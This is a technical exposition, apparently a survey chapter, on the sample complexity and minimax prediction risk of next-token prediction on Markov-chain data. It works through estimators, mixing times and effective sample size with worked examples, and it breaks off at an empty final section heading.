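# Sample complexity of next-token prediction on Markovian data

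## Next-token prediction, Markov chains and what a generalisation bound says

Next-token prediction is the task of giving a probability to every symbol that could come next in a sequence. Large language models learn mainly by doing this on very large collections of text. The symbols, called tokens, are usually words or pieces of words. The vocabulary is the finite set of all tokens, and V is its size. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, put V for large language models at roughly 30,000 to 100,000. The sample complexity of the task is the number of training tokens or sequences a learner needs to bring its error below a chosen level.

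Much of statistical learning theory assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution. Each token in a text depends on the tokens before it, so the theory does not apply directly. The simplest source with such dependence is a Markov chain, in which the distribution of the next token depends only on the last few. Andrey Markov introduced these chains in 1906 and later used them to study the vowels in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Claude Shannon used them to imitate English. Drawing each word given only the word before it, he obtained text such as "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer that the character". Such a chain is a poor model of language, but it is useful for theory because the true next-token distribution is fully known. One can therefore measure a predictor's error exactly and prove how fast it falls as the data grow.

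### Chains and blocks

A sequence of tokens X₁, X₂, … is an order-k Markov chain if the distribution of the next token given all earlier tokens depends only on the last k, called the context, and this rule is the same at every position. When k = 1, the probabilities form a V × V transition matrix M, whose entry M(i, j) is the probability that token j follows token i. Each row sums to one. A stationary distribution π is a distribution over tokens that one step of the chain leaves unchanged, so πM = π. If the first token is drawn from π, every later token has the same distribution, and the chain is stationary.

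The running example is a chain with two tokens, a and b. After a, the next token is b with probability p = 0.2. After b, the next token is a with probability q = 0.6. The rows of M are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4). The stationary distribution of any two-token chain is π = (q, p)/(p + q), which here gives 0.75 for a and 0.25 for b. The probability of a stays the same after one step: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75.

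An order-k chain on tokens is a first-order chain on blocks of k tokens. Let the state at time t be the block (Xₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, Xₜ). The next block drops the oldest token and appends the new one, and the distribution of the new token depends only on the current block. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, use a convenient second-order case in which two independent copies of a two-token chain alternate, one on the odd positions and one on the even. The next token then depends on the token two places back and on nothing else. With the probabilities of the running example, the block chain has this transition matrix:

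| Current block | to aa | to ab | to ba | to bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| ba | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| bb | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The chain's stationary distribution gives the four blocks weights of 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16. Neighbouring tokens are independent of each other, so a predictor that uses only the latest token can do no better than always output the frequencies 0.75 and 0.25. The context window ℓ, the number of previous tokens a model can use, must reach at least as far back as the dependence does.

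The block construction extends any theorem about first-order chains to chains of order k, but with a much larger state space. There are Vᵏ blocks, and each has only V possible successors because consecutive blocks share k − 1 tokens, so there are Vᵏ(V − 1) free probabilities. With V = 30,000 and k = 2, that is about 2.7 × 10¹³. Kong and colleagues point out that a given context appears T/Vᵏ times on average in a sequence of length T, which is almost never for realistic vocabularies. They add that this count does not account for the structure of the probabilities, since contexts with similar meanings have similar continuations.

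### Log loss and the part of it that learning can remove

Suppose that a predictor gives the next token x the probability Q(x|c) in context c, where the true probability is P(x|c). Its log loss, or cross-entropy, is −log Q(x|c) for the token x that occurs. Logarithms here are natural, and the unit is the nat. The expected loss in context c splits in one line:

Σₓ P(x|c) log 1/Q(x|c) = Σₓ P(x|c) log 1/P(x|c) + Σₓ P(x|c) log P(x|c)/Q(x|c).

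The first term on the right is the entropy of the next token in that context, which does not depend on Q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P, which is never negative and is zero only when Q = P. Averaged over contexts, the expected loss is the conditional entropy plus the expected KL divergence, and better prediction can remove only the KL divergence.

In the running example, the entropy is 0.500 nats after a and 0.673 nats after b, so the conditional entropy is 0.75 × 0.500 + 0.25 × 0.673 = 0.544 nats. No predictor has a lower expected loss on this source. A uniform guess has a loss of log 2 = 0.693 nats. For vocabularies of 30,000 to 100,000 tokens, its loss is between 10.3 and 11.5 nats. A bound that only limits a model's loss to some number above log V is vacuous, since a uniform guess satisfies it without any training. On real text the true P is unknown, so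 we can measure the sum of the conditional entropy and the KL divergence, but not the KL divergence separately.

### Fifteen tokens by hand

Suppose that the running chain has produced the sequence

a a a b a a a a b a a a b a a.

It contains fourteen transitions. The raw estimate of P(x|c) is C(c, x)/C(c), where C(c, x) is the number of times x followed c and C(c) is the number of times anything followed c. The add-one estimator, or Laplace's rule, first adds one to every count, which gives (C(c, x) + 1)/(C(c) + V).

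| Context | Followed by a | Followed by b | P(b), true | P(b), raw | P(b), add-one | KL error, raw | KL error, add-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.273 | 0.308 | 0.014 | 0.030 |
| b | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | infinite | 0.105 |

After a, the raw estimate is better, because add-one smoothing pulls every row towards the uniform distribution. After b, the raw estimate gives bb probability zero because that pair did not occur in the sample, so the first bb in new data incurs an infinite loss. Yet the raw estimate's average loss on the fifteen tokens, 0.460 nats, is the lowest of any first-order table. Empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the model in a class with the lowest average training loss, therefore selects the raw estimate when the class contains every such table. Its training loss is below the source's entropy of 0.544 nats, which is a sign that the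 table has fitted chance features of the sample.

Both estimators extend to any order k by counting what followed each context of k tokens, and the resulting table of probabilities is a (k+1)-gram model. The add-one table above has a π-weighted KL error of 0.75 × 0.030 + 0.25 × 0.105 = 0.048 nats. A predictor that ignored the context and always output the true frequencies 0.75 and 0.25 would have an error of 0.019 nats. The dependence in this chain is too weak to be worth estimating from fifteen tokens.

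### Four quantities under one name

Authors use "generalisation" for several different quantities, and theorems about one of them need not carry over to another.

Prediction risk is the expected KL divergence between the true and the predicted next-token distribution. Han, Jana and Wu (2021), in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, consider a learner who observes one stationary sequence and must predict the next token, so the relevant context is the one that ends the training sequence. The fifteen tokens end in *a*, and the KL divergence there is 0.030. The risk is the average of this divergence over all sequences the chain could have produced, and the minimax risk is the lowest worst-case risk over chains that any predictor can achieve.

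Out-of-sample error is the KL error at the contexts of a fresh sequence from the same source, which is 0.048 in the example. In-sample error is the KL error at the training contexts, still measured against the true distributions rather than the tokens that followed. Eleven of the fourteen training contexts were a and three were b, so the in-sample error is 0.046. The generalisation gap is the expected loss on fresh data minus the average loss on the training data. For the add-one table, the expected loss is 0.544 + 0.048 = 0.592 and the average training loss is 0.511, so the gap is 0.081.

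| Quantity | What it compares | After the 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction risk | truth and prediction, where the training sequence ends | 0.030 (this sequence only) |
| In-sample error | truth and prediction, at the training contexts | 0.046 |
| Out-of-sample error | truth and prediction, at fresh contexts | 0.048 |
| Generalisation gap | loss on fresh data and loss on training data | 0.081 |

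The first three values are close here because the chain switches tokens often. They differ more when it switches rarely. Suppose a chain switches with probability 0.001 at each step and all fifteen tokens in the sequence are a. The add-one table then has an error of 0.059 after a, which is both the in-sample error and the error at the end of the sequence. It has no data after b, so it assigns each token probability one half, with an error of 0.685. A fresh sequence starts with b half the time, so the out-of-sample error is about 0.37. More generally, Han and Wu note in *Next-symbol Prediction from Compression* that a chain that moves very slowly is easy to predict, even though its transition probabilities are impossible to estimate.

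This distinction affects how to read several of the best-known results. Yüksel and Flammarion (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity of Next-Token Prediction*, prove separate rates for in-sample and out-of-sample error on order-k chains, and only the out-of-sample rate depends on how fast the chain mixes. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, bound the expected loss when the training contexts are kept and the next tokens are drawn afresh. They state that this gives no guarantee for new contexts, but argue that memorising the training tokens would not give a low expected loss, because the next token is uncertain in most contexts. They also approximated this loss by drawing the next tokens from the language model LLaMA2-7B, and for GPT-2 models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters it correlated at 97.9%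 with average accuracy on other tasks. That is good evidence that the quantity is informative, though it comes from a single family of models, and the bound is still an in-sample one.

Other titles should be read with similar care. The "generalization bounds" of Kong and colleagues bound the excess risk (the KL term) at the end of a fresh document. Li et al. (2025), in *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining*, relate what they call generalisation ability to the number of sequences, their maximum length and the number of model parameters. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, bound the gap.

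A small generalisation gap does not imply good prediction. Suppose a two-token chain switches tokens with probability 0.99 at every step. A model that always assigns probability one half to each token has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693 nats, on every sequence, so its gap is zero. The entropy of the source is only 0.056 nats, so nearly all of the loss is avoidable. Trained networks can also have avoidable loss without a gap. Makkuva and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a chain with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, using the same weights to encode input tokens and to score output tokens. Whatever the current token was, the model predicted the second token with probability 0.385, its stationary frequency. The correct probabilities are 0.5 after the first token and 0.2 after the second. The model's expected loss is 0.666 nats on both training and fresh sequences, compared with an entropy of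 0.619 nats.

The gap can also widen while prediction improves. In Kavian and colleagues' experiments on TinyStories, a collection of short stories, longer contexts lowered the test loss over a substantial range of lengths, but the training loss fell faster. A bound on the gap is therefore informative about prediction only when combined with the training loss. Adding the two gives an upper bound on the expected loss, and subtracting the entropy, if it is known, gives a bound on the KL error.

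### Why tokens are not independent examples

The independent case shows what goes wrong. Let n tokens be independent draws from a distribution P, and let C(x) count the occurrences of x. Han and Wu bound the risk of the add-one estimator in a few steps. Because the logarithm is concave, the expected KL divergence is at most

log Σₓ P(x)² (n + V) E(1/(C(x) + 1)).

Because C(x) is a binomial count, E(1/(C(x) + 1)) ≤ 1/((n + 1)P(x)). Substituting this bounds the risk by log((n + V)/(n + 1)), which is at most (V − 1)/(n + 1). This bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tokens, whatever P is.

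The same argument, with C(c) in place of n, does not directly apply to each row of a chain, because the number of visits to a row depends on the outcomes of earlier visits. Each time the chain stays at b, for example, it visits b again. Given the number of visits, the counts in the row are therefore no longer binomial. The sequence also determines which row is used for the final prediction, and that choice is correlated with the counts.

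Overlapping contexts add a further dependence, between terms of the training loss. A model with window ℓ uses each token once as a target and up to ℓ times as context for later targets, so changing one token can alter ℓ + 1 terms of the loss. Many proofs for independent data replace one training example with a fresh one and leave the others unchanged. Kavian and colleagues note that this cannot be done in a sequence, because the distribution of the later tokens depends on the token being replaced.

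For the same reason, N sequences of length T are not NT independent examples. In the earlier chain that switches with probability 0.001, the long-run share of a is one half. Suppose we estimate this share from 10,000 tokens in total. If the tokens were independent, the standard error would be 0.005. With 100 independent sequences of 100 tokens each, it is 0.048, almost the same as for 100 independent tokens. With a single sequence of 10,000 tokens, it is 0.154, because the sequence contains only about ten switches. How much information a dependent token adds depends on the mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the starting point hardly affects the chain's distribution, or on the closely related spectral gap of the transition matrix. However, the next token can still be predicted well when the long-run share is estimated poorly.

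Counting whole sequences as the examples can restore independence, since separate documents may well be independent of one another, but it makes the sample far smaller. Lotfi and colleagues blame the small number of documents for the looseness of earlier bounds, which were non-vacuous only for models so heavily compressed that they wrote ungrammatical text. Kong and colleagues keep their examples independent by training on only the last token of each document, whereas in practice every token serves as a target. Drawing context-and-token pairs at random from a fixed pool would also restore independence, but Lotfi and colleagues object that nobody trains language models that way and that the guarantee would cover only the rest of the pool. Yüksel describes the aim of the newer work as a bound f(N, T) that shrinks with both the number and the length of the sequences.

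### What a transformer computes

A transformer with fixed weights is a function from a context of at most ℓ tokens to a probability distribution over the V tokens. It first turns each token into a vector and adds a vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. In each layer, an attention step computes a score between each position and every position up to and including it, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. It averages the vectors at those positions using these weights, multiplies the average by a learned matrix, and adds the result to the position's own vector. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, another matrix turns the final position's vector into V numbers, the logits. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by the sum of the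 exponentials to produce probabilities. Training adjusts the matrices, usually by gradient steps, to lower the average log loss. For contexts of full length, the transformer is an (ℓ+1)-gram model with V^ℓ rows, which it computes on demand from far fewer weights. Changing a weight therefore changes many rows, so data about one context can improve the prediction in another, which is impossible in a model that keeps separate counts for each context.

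### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | number of tokens in the vocabulary |
| k | order of the Markov chain that produces the data |
| ℓ | context window of the model |
| N, T | number of training sequences and length of each |
| n = NT | total number of training tokens |
| M, π | transition matrix and stationary distribution |
| P, Q | true and predicted next-token distributions |
| f ≍ g | f and g agree up to constant factors |

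The literature has no common notation. Kavian and colleagues write d for V and ρ for ℓ. Han and Wu write k for the vocabulary size and m for the order. Kong and colleagues write W for the vocabulary size, r for the order and n for the number of documents.

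## The lowest possible prediction error when nothing is assumed about the chain

For one stationary sequence from a first-order chain, N = 1 and n = T. Let P(·|i) be the true distribution of the next token after token i, and let Q(·|i) be the learner's, which may depend on the whole observed sequence. In symbols, the minimax prediction risk of the previous section is

Risk(V, n) = min over Q, max over chains, of E[KL(P(·|Xₙ) ‖ Q(·|Xₙ))].

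The maximum covers every transition matrix on V tokens, with any of its stationary distributions. It includes chains that never leave their first token, chains that alternate between two tokens, and chains in which some tokens almost never occur. Rare tokens add little to the prediction error, because an error in estimating row i of the matrix counts only when the observed sequence ends in token i.

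### The rates

For n independent tokens with V fixed, the minimax risk approaches (V − 1)/(2n) as n grows, which is half the add-one bound from the previous section. The parametric rate is a risk proportional to the number of free parameters divided by n. A first-order chain has V(V − 1) free probabilities, so its parametric rate is V²/n up to a constant.

Markov chains do not attain this rate in the worst case. Falahatgar, Orlitsky and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Markov distributions*, showed that for two tokens the minimax risk is of order log log n / n. *On Learning Markov Chains* (2018) turned to larger vocabularies and gave a lower bound of order V log log n / n and an upper bound of order V² log log n / n. The proof of that upper bound tacitly assumed that the chain mixes well, as Han, Jana and Wu noticed. In *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap* they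 proved that, for V ≥ 3 and n at least a constant times V²,

Risk(V, n) ≍ (V²/n) log(n/V²).

For fixed V, this exceeds the 2018 upper bound once n is large, so the earlier bound cannot hold for all chains. For chains of fixed order k ≥ 2 and any V ≥ 2, they found the rate (Vᵏ⁺¹/n) log(n/Vᵏ⁺¹), with constants that depend on k. The table gives the formulas' values at a million tokens, with every unknown constant set to one.

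| Source | Rate | Value at n = 10⁶, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tokens, V = 100 | (V − 1)/(2n) | 0.00005 |
| First order, V = 2 | log log n / n | 0.000003 |
| First order, V = 3 | (V²/n) log(n/V²) | 0.0001 |
| First order, V = 100 | (V²/n) log(n/V²) | 0.046 |
| Second order, V = 2 | (V³/n) log(n/V³) | 0.00009 |

For the first-order chain on 100 tokens, the parametric rate would be 0.01 nats, so the logarithm raises the error by a factor of 4.6. The same results also give sample complexities. To reach a target error ε with d free probabilities, a learner needs about d/ε tokens if they are independent, about (d/ε) log log(1/ε) if they come from a two-token chain, and about (d/ε) log(1/ε) if they come from a first-order chain on three or more tokens.

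### The upper bound: from compression to prediction

The upper bound comes from data compression. A code built from a distribution Q over whole sequences spends about −log Q(x₁…xₙ) nats on the sequence x₁…xₙ. The redundancy of Q is its expected excess over a code built from the true distribution, for the worst chain:

Red(Q) = max over chains of E[log P(X₁…Xₙ)/Q(X₁…Xₙ)].

Any rule that predicts one token at a time defines such a Q, since the probability of a sequence is the product of the rule's predictions along it. Suppose the rule gives the first token probability 1/V and then uses the add-one estimator on the transitions so far. The counts C(i, j) and C(i) are those of the previous section, with token i as the context. Each visit to i raises one numerator and the denominator by one, so the predictions made in row i multiply to

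∏ⱼ C(i, j)! / [V(V + 1)…(C(i) + V − 1)].

The competitor is the chain that fits the sequence best in hindsight. Its transition probabilities are the raw frequencies, so row i contributes ∏ⱼ (C(i, j)/C(i)) raised to the power C(i, j). To bound this product, imagine C(i) independent draws with those frequencies. Every ordering of the observed outcomes has exactly this probability, and there are C(i)!/∏ⱼ C(i, j)! orderings. Their probabilities add up to at most one, so the product is at most ∏ⱼ C(i, j)!/C(i)!. Dividing by the add-one product shows that hindsight beats the add-one rule in row i by a factor of at most

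V(V + 1)…(C(i) + V − 1)/C(i)!,

which is the number of ways to divide C(i) visits among V successors. The logarithm of this number is at most (V − 1)[log(1 + C(i)/(V − 1)) + 1]. Because the logarithm is concave, the sum over rows is largest when all rows have equally many visits. Adding log V for the first token gives, for every chain and every sequence,

log P(x₁…xₙ)/Q(x₁…xₙ) ≤ V(V − 1)[log(1 + (n − 1)/(V(V − 1))) + 1] + log V.

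The redundancy of the add-one rule is therefore at most of order V² log(n/V²). This bound holds however slowly the chain mixes, because the argument only counts arrangements and applies to each sequence separately. The usual analysis of such estimators relies on showing that the counts stay close to their expected values, which fails when the chain mixes slowly.

The fifteen tokens of the previous section illustrate the bound. The 11 visits to row a can be split between two successors in 12 ways, and the 3 visits to row b in 4 ways. The first token contributes a factor of 2, so the add-one rule's loss exceeds that of any chain by at most log(2 × 12 × 4) = 4.56 nats. The rule gives the sequence probability 1/15,840, a total loss of 9.67 nats. This is 1.24 nats more than the true chain's loss of 8.43 and 3.22 nats more than the loss of 6.45 for the best table in hindsight.

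By the chain rule for KL divergence, the redundancy for any given chain is the sum of the prediction rule's expected KL errors after 0, 1, …, n − 1 tokens, whereas the risk concerns a single prediction. The average of these errors is small, but the error after exactly n tokens could still be large for some chain, since different chains may be hardest to predict at different sample sizes.

Averaging the predictor itself removes this difficulty. Apply the add-one rule to the last token alone, then to the last two tokens, and so on up to all n, and take the mean of the n predictions:

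Q̄(·|x₁…xₙ) = (1/n) Σₜ Q(·|last t tokens), with t running from 1 to n.

KL divergence is convex in the predicted distribution, so the error of this mean is at most the mean of the n errors. Since the chain has order one, the true next-token distribution is the same whether we condition on the last t tokens or on all of them. Since the chain is stationary, the last t tokens and the next one have the same joint distribution as the first t + 1 tokens. The expected error with a window of t tokens is therefore the add-one rule's expected error after its first t tokens. These errors add up to at most the redundancy over n + 1 tokens, and hence

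Risk(V, n) ≤ (V(V − 1)/n)[log(1 + n/(V(V − 1))) + 1] + (log V)/n.

This bound has explicit constants. For V = 100 and n = 10⁶, it is 0.056 nats for every stationary chain. The predictor can be computed in time proportional to nV. In the tutorial by Han and Wu, some formulas for the redundancy mistakenly include a factor of 1/n, and the order-k rate is missing a factor of V. The formulas here follow the original theorems.

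Averaging over windows is mainly a proof technique. On the fifteen tokens, the windows' estimates of the probability of b lie between 0.3 and 0.5 and average 0.365. The true value is 0.2, so the KL error is 0.064 nats, compared with 0.030 for the ordinary add-one estimator on all the data. The error is larger because short windows discard information. However, Han, Jana and Wu left open whether the ordinary add-one estimator, or any estimator that adds a fixed constant, attains the optimal rate in the worst case.

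The short windows also produce the logarithm in the bound. If the error after t tokens is d/t, its mean over t = 1, …, n is about d(log n)/n. Han, Jiang and Wu (2024) note in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* that for independent tokens the same argument gives a bound that is too large by a factor of log n. They also extend the argument to stationary sources with unlimited memory, such as hidden Markov models, by adding a term for the influence of tokens outside the window. *Polynomial-Time Minimax Prediction for Stationary Renewal Processes* (2026) applies this extension to sequences of events with independent random waiting times between them.

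### The lower bound: a lazy state

For Markov chains on three or more tokens the logarithm is real. A slow chain can make the amount of useful data random, and a learner who happens to get very little of it has a large error. Han, Jana and Wu show this first for three tokens, with the following transition matrix:

| Current token | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 2/n | 1/n | 1/n |
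| 2 | 1/n | 1 − 1/n − p | p |
| 3 | 1/n | p | 1 − 1/n − p |

The chain stays at token 1, the lazy state, for n/2 steps on average. Tokens 2 and 3 form a small chain of their own, whose switching probability p is the only unknown. For large n, with probability about 0.155, the sequence starts at token 1, leaves it once and does not return. In that case the departure time is nearly uniform between 1 and n − 1, in the sense that the most likely time is at most about e times as likely as the least likely one.

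The steps at token 1 carry no information about p. The m steps after the departure are roughly m flips of a coin with bias p. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, no estimate from m flips has a mean squared error below 1/(6(m + 2)). Pinsker's inequality, which bounds KL divergence from below by a squared distance between distributions, turns this into a lower bound on the prediction error. Since m is nearly uniform between 0 and n, averaging 1/(m + 2) over m gives an expected prediction error of at least order (log n)/n.

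The average of 1/m, where m is the number of useful flips the learner gets, is much larger than one divided by the average of m. For n = 10⁶, m averages about 500,000, and the reciprocal of that is 2 × 10⁻⁶, while the average of 1/m is 14.4 × 10⁻⁶. Sequences with 10 to 100 useful flips are rare, but they add as much to the risk as those with 100,000 to a million.

For larger V the construction attaches a lazy state to a symmetric chain on the other V − 1 tokens, whose transition matrix is unknown. The lazy state now has stationary probability one half, and the chain leaves it with probability 1/n at each step. Every departure time between 1 and n − 1 has a probability of at least 1/(2en). After the departure, the remaining tokens are a stationary sequence from the small chain. Predicting the large chain after n tokens is therefore at least as hard, up to a constant, as predicting the small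 chain after a random number of tokens between 1 and n − 1. The average error over these lengths is again a redundancy divided by n:

Risk(V, n) ≥ ((n − 1)/(2en²)) [Redₛ(V − 1, n) − log(V − 1)],

where Redₛ(V − 1, n) is the lowest redundancy that any Q can achieve on symmetric chains with V − 1 tokens.

The proof must again allow for different chains being hardest at different lengths, so it draws the small chain at random from one prior and uses that prior at every length. The lowest possible expected error after t tokens is then the mutual information between the small chain and token t + 1, given the first t tokens. Summed over t, these errors equal the mutual information between the small chain and the whole sequence. By a classical theorem, the largest such total over all priors equals the lowest redundancy.

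The proof still needs a prior for which the total is large. It uses one with about V²/8 free parameters, each uniform on an interval of width about 1/V. A sequence of n tokens determines each parameter to within a constant multiple of 1/√n, which gives about log(√n/V) = ½ log(n/V²) nats of information per parameter. The total is then about (V²/16) log(n/V²), and dividing by n gives the same form as the upper bound.

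For first-order chains, the construction needs at least three tokens. With two, removing the lazy state leaves a chain on a single token, which has no unknown probabilities. The requirement is really on the number of contexts, and a second-order chain on two tokens has four, which is enough. Han, Jana and Wu make the block 11 lazy and put the unknown p in the rows for 12 and 22. The minimax risk is then of order (log n)/n, so the slower-growing factor log log n appears only for first-order chains on two tokens.

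The upper and lower bounds have the same form, but for very large n their constants differ by a factor of about 87. The lower bound is positive only when n exceeds roughly 2,200V², or 2 × 10⁷ tokens for V = 100. The hard chains suggest why it is weak for smaller samples. Their transition probabilities within the small chain are all between 0.5 and 1.5 times the uniform value, and on such rows a uniform guess has an average error of only 0.043 nats. The figure of 0.046 nats for V = 100 and a million tokens is therefore only a rough indication of the error's scale. The proofs guarantee that an error of 0.056 nats is achievable in that case, but they do not rule out a better predictor.

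### Two tokens

With two tokens, a and b, the difficult sequences are those with exactly one switch, such as a…ab…b. Suppose that the final run consists of r tokens b. The learner has then never seen the chain leave b, and must still give that event a probability. An estimator that adds α to each count gives it roughly α/r. Han and Wu work out what this costs if the true switching probability is 1/n in both directions. Each run length r then has a probability of order 1/n, and the expected error from these sequences is, up to constants, at least

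(log(1/α) + α log n)/n.

The term log(1/α) is the loss from giving too little probability to a switch, and α log n is the loss from giving a switch too much probability after a short run. The add-one estimator has α = 1 and an error of order (log n)/n. The sum of the two terms is smallest at α = 1/log n, where it is log log n + 1. For n = 10⁶, this choice reduces the sum from 13.8 to 3.6. The optimal predictor of Falahatgar and colleagues therefore uses the add-one estimator on most sequences but adds only about 1/log n to each count when the sequence contains a single switch.

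No other rule can remove the remaining log log n. Suppose the chain leaves a with probability 1/n and leaves b with a probability that is one of a series of values, each smaller than the last by a factor of about log n. After a run of r tokens b, all values well below 1/r fit the data about equally well, and there can be of the order of log n / log log n of them. If the true value is near 1/r, the best predictor must still allow for all the smaller ones, so its estimate is too low by a factor of the order of log n / log log n. This error adds the logarithm of that factor to the log loss, and the logarithm grows like log log n.

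### What each additional token of context costs

The upper bound for order k has the same proof. There are now Vᵏ rows instead of V, and the averaging uses only windows of at least k tokens. The redundancy of the add-one rule becomes at most

Vᵏ(V − 1)[log(1 + (n − k)/(Vᵏ(V − 1))) + 1] + k log V.

The lower bound uses a block of k identical tokens in place of the lazy state. The table shows the consequences for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Its last column gives the number of training tokens needed for the rate to fall to 0.1 nats when its constant is set to one.

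| Order k | Entries in the table, Vᵏ⁺¹ | Tokens for a risk of 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 3 | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |

At the parametric rate, ten tokens per entry would be enough for this error, and the logarithm raises the number to 36. Slow mixing therefore multiplies the required number of tokens by 3.6 here, whereas each additional token of context multiplies it by 50,000. For realistic vocabularies, the size of the table affects this number far more than the dependence between the tokens does.

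With fewer tokens than table entries, the worst-case risk does not become small. For first-order chains with n far below V², Han, Jana and Wu conjecture that it is of order log(V²/n). If the constant is again one, the risk would be 3.2 nats for V = 50,000 and n = 10⁸, compared with at most 10.8 nats for a uniform guess.

The lower bound applies to every method of predicting from the data, including a transformer that shares weights between contexts. A model that predicts all chains in a smaller class well from far fewer tokens must predict some other order-k chains badly. Any guarantee with a realistic sample size therefore has to restrict the class of chains, for example to those described by a few parameters.

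### What the rates imply for text

The minimax rate limits the error a learner can guarantee for every chain. It does not give the number of tokens needed to learn a particular source, and the hard chains in the proof are very different from text. Apart from a symmetry condition, their transition probabilities are independent of one another, so data about one context reveal almost nothing about another. Within the small chain, every token is also about equally likely to follow every other. In text, a few continuations usually have most of the probability, and similar contexts have similar continuations. A learner that uses this structure can do much better than the worst case. The impossibly large numbers in the last table are therefore an argument against unrestricted count tables as a model of language learning, and should not be read as estimates of how much text a language model needs.

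The proof of the logarithmic factor uses a different chain for each n, since the probability of leaving the lazy state is of order 1/n. The argument doesn't carry over to a fixed chain, because as n grows the sequence eventually leaves and re-enters that state many times. For a fixed vocabulary and a spectral gap bounded away from zero, the risk falls at the parametric rate.

The upper bound is also weaker for text than it may appear, because it covers only the continuation of the training sequence, whereas developers usually test a language model on other documents. As with the slow two-token chain of the previous section, a fresh sequence may start in a state that never occurred in training, a difficulty that *Bounds for Learning Lossless Source Coding* (2020) also raises. In the three-token chain with a lazy state, a training sequence of length n consists entirely of token 1 with probability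 about 0.045. A fresh sequence starts at token 2 or 3 with probability 2/3, and the learner then knows nothing about p. If p is uniform, the best possible prediction in that case has an expected error of 0.193 nats. For every large n, some chain therefore has an out-of-sample error of at least 0.045 × 2/3 × 0.193, or about 0.006 nats, so without assumptions about the chain, no amount of data from a single sequence guarantees that this error will vanish.

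Several independent sequences help much more than one long one. With ten of them, the probability that all ten contain only token 1 is below 10⁻¹³. Bondaschi and Gastpar (2026), in *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing*, study this setting using "batch regret", the total excess log loss on a fresh sequence after training on a number of independent sequences from the same source. Their results for Markov chains cover two tokens and assume that all transition probabilities stay above a positive constant, which excludes lazy states. The results therefore don't extend the minimax rates to fresh sequences from arbitrary chains.

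The upper bound has two further limitations. Its proof uses stationarity to replace the last t tokens with the first t, and Han, Jana and Wu do not know whether the rate holds without that assumption. Text is at best approximately stationary, because documents have openings and endings. The risk is also an average over training sequences, so it can be small even if the error is large on an occasional sequence. For independent tokens, *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) gives nearly optimal bounds that hold with high probability, and leaves the prediction of Markov chains to future work.

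## Mixing: how much a dependent token is worth

The worst-case rates of the previous section come from chains that almost never leave one state. For faster chains, a bound that accounts for how quickly dependence on the past decays may give a smaller error. Whether dependence reduces the information in a sample depends on what one wants to learn. The usual view is that it does. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models*, argue that a sequence contains less information than its number of observations suggests, because a forecaster who knows the past can already partly predict the next observation. This section uses the example of a chain on two tokens, a and b, that switches with probability 0.01 at every step and runs for n = 10,000 tokens.

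### How fast a chain forgets

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The mixing time is the smallest t for which the distribution of the token t steps ahead is within 1/4 of π in this distance, whatever the starting token. In the example, the distance from π after t steps is ½ × 0.98ᵗ, so the mixing time is 35.

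The number 0.98 is the transition matrix's second eigenvalue, which for two tokens is one minus the sum of the two switching probabilities. The spectral gap γ is therefore 0.02, and its inverse, 50 steps, is the relaxation time. A chain is reversible if, in the long run, it moves from i to j as often as from j to i. For finite reversible chains, Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, gives

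(1/γ − 1) log 2 ≤ mixing time ≤ [2 log 2 + log(1/π_min)]/(2γ),

where π_min is the smallest stationary probability. In the example these limits are 34 and 52. A very rare token weakens the upper limit, but only through a logarithm.

Chains on blocks of two or more tokens are not reversible in general, since ab can follow aa but aa can never follow ab. For non-reversible chains, Paulin introduced the pseudo-spectral gap γ_ps. Going r steps backward in time and then r steps forward is one step of a reversible chain, and γ_ps is the largest value, over all r, of that chain's spectral gap divided by r. With blocks of k tokens, when r < k this round trip leaves the oldest token in place, so the gap is zero. The pseudo-spectral gap is thus at most 1/k, even if the tokens are independent.

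### From 10,000 tokens to 101

Suppose we estimate the long-run share of a, which is one half, by its share in the sequence. Two tokens d steps apart have correlation 0.98ᵈ. Together, these correlations make the variance of the estimate (1 + 0.98)/(1 − 0.98) = 99 times what it would be with independent tokens. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same variance, here 10,000/99, or about 101. The standard error is 0.05, compared with 0.005 for independent tokens.

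A small gap can also make dependent tokens worth more than independent ones. If the chain switches with probability 0.99 instead, the second eigenvalue is −0.98 and the gap is again 0.02. The tokens now alternate almost perfectly, so the share of a is nearly always close to one half. The variance of this share is 99 times smaller than for independent tokens, so the 10,000 tokens are worth nearly a million independent draws. But for the number of a's at even positions minus the number at odd positions, the alternating chain is as unfavourable as the slow chain is for the share. Effective sample size therefore depends on both the chain and the quantity being estimated, and the gap only sets a lower limit on it.

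### Where the mixing time enters the bounds

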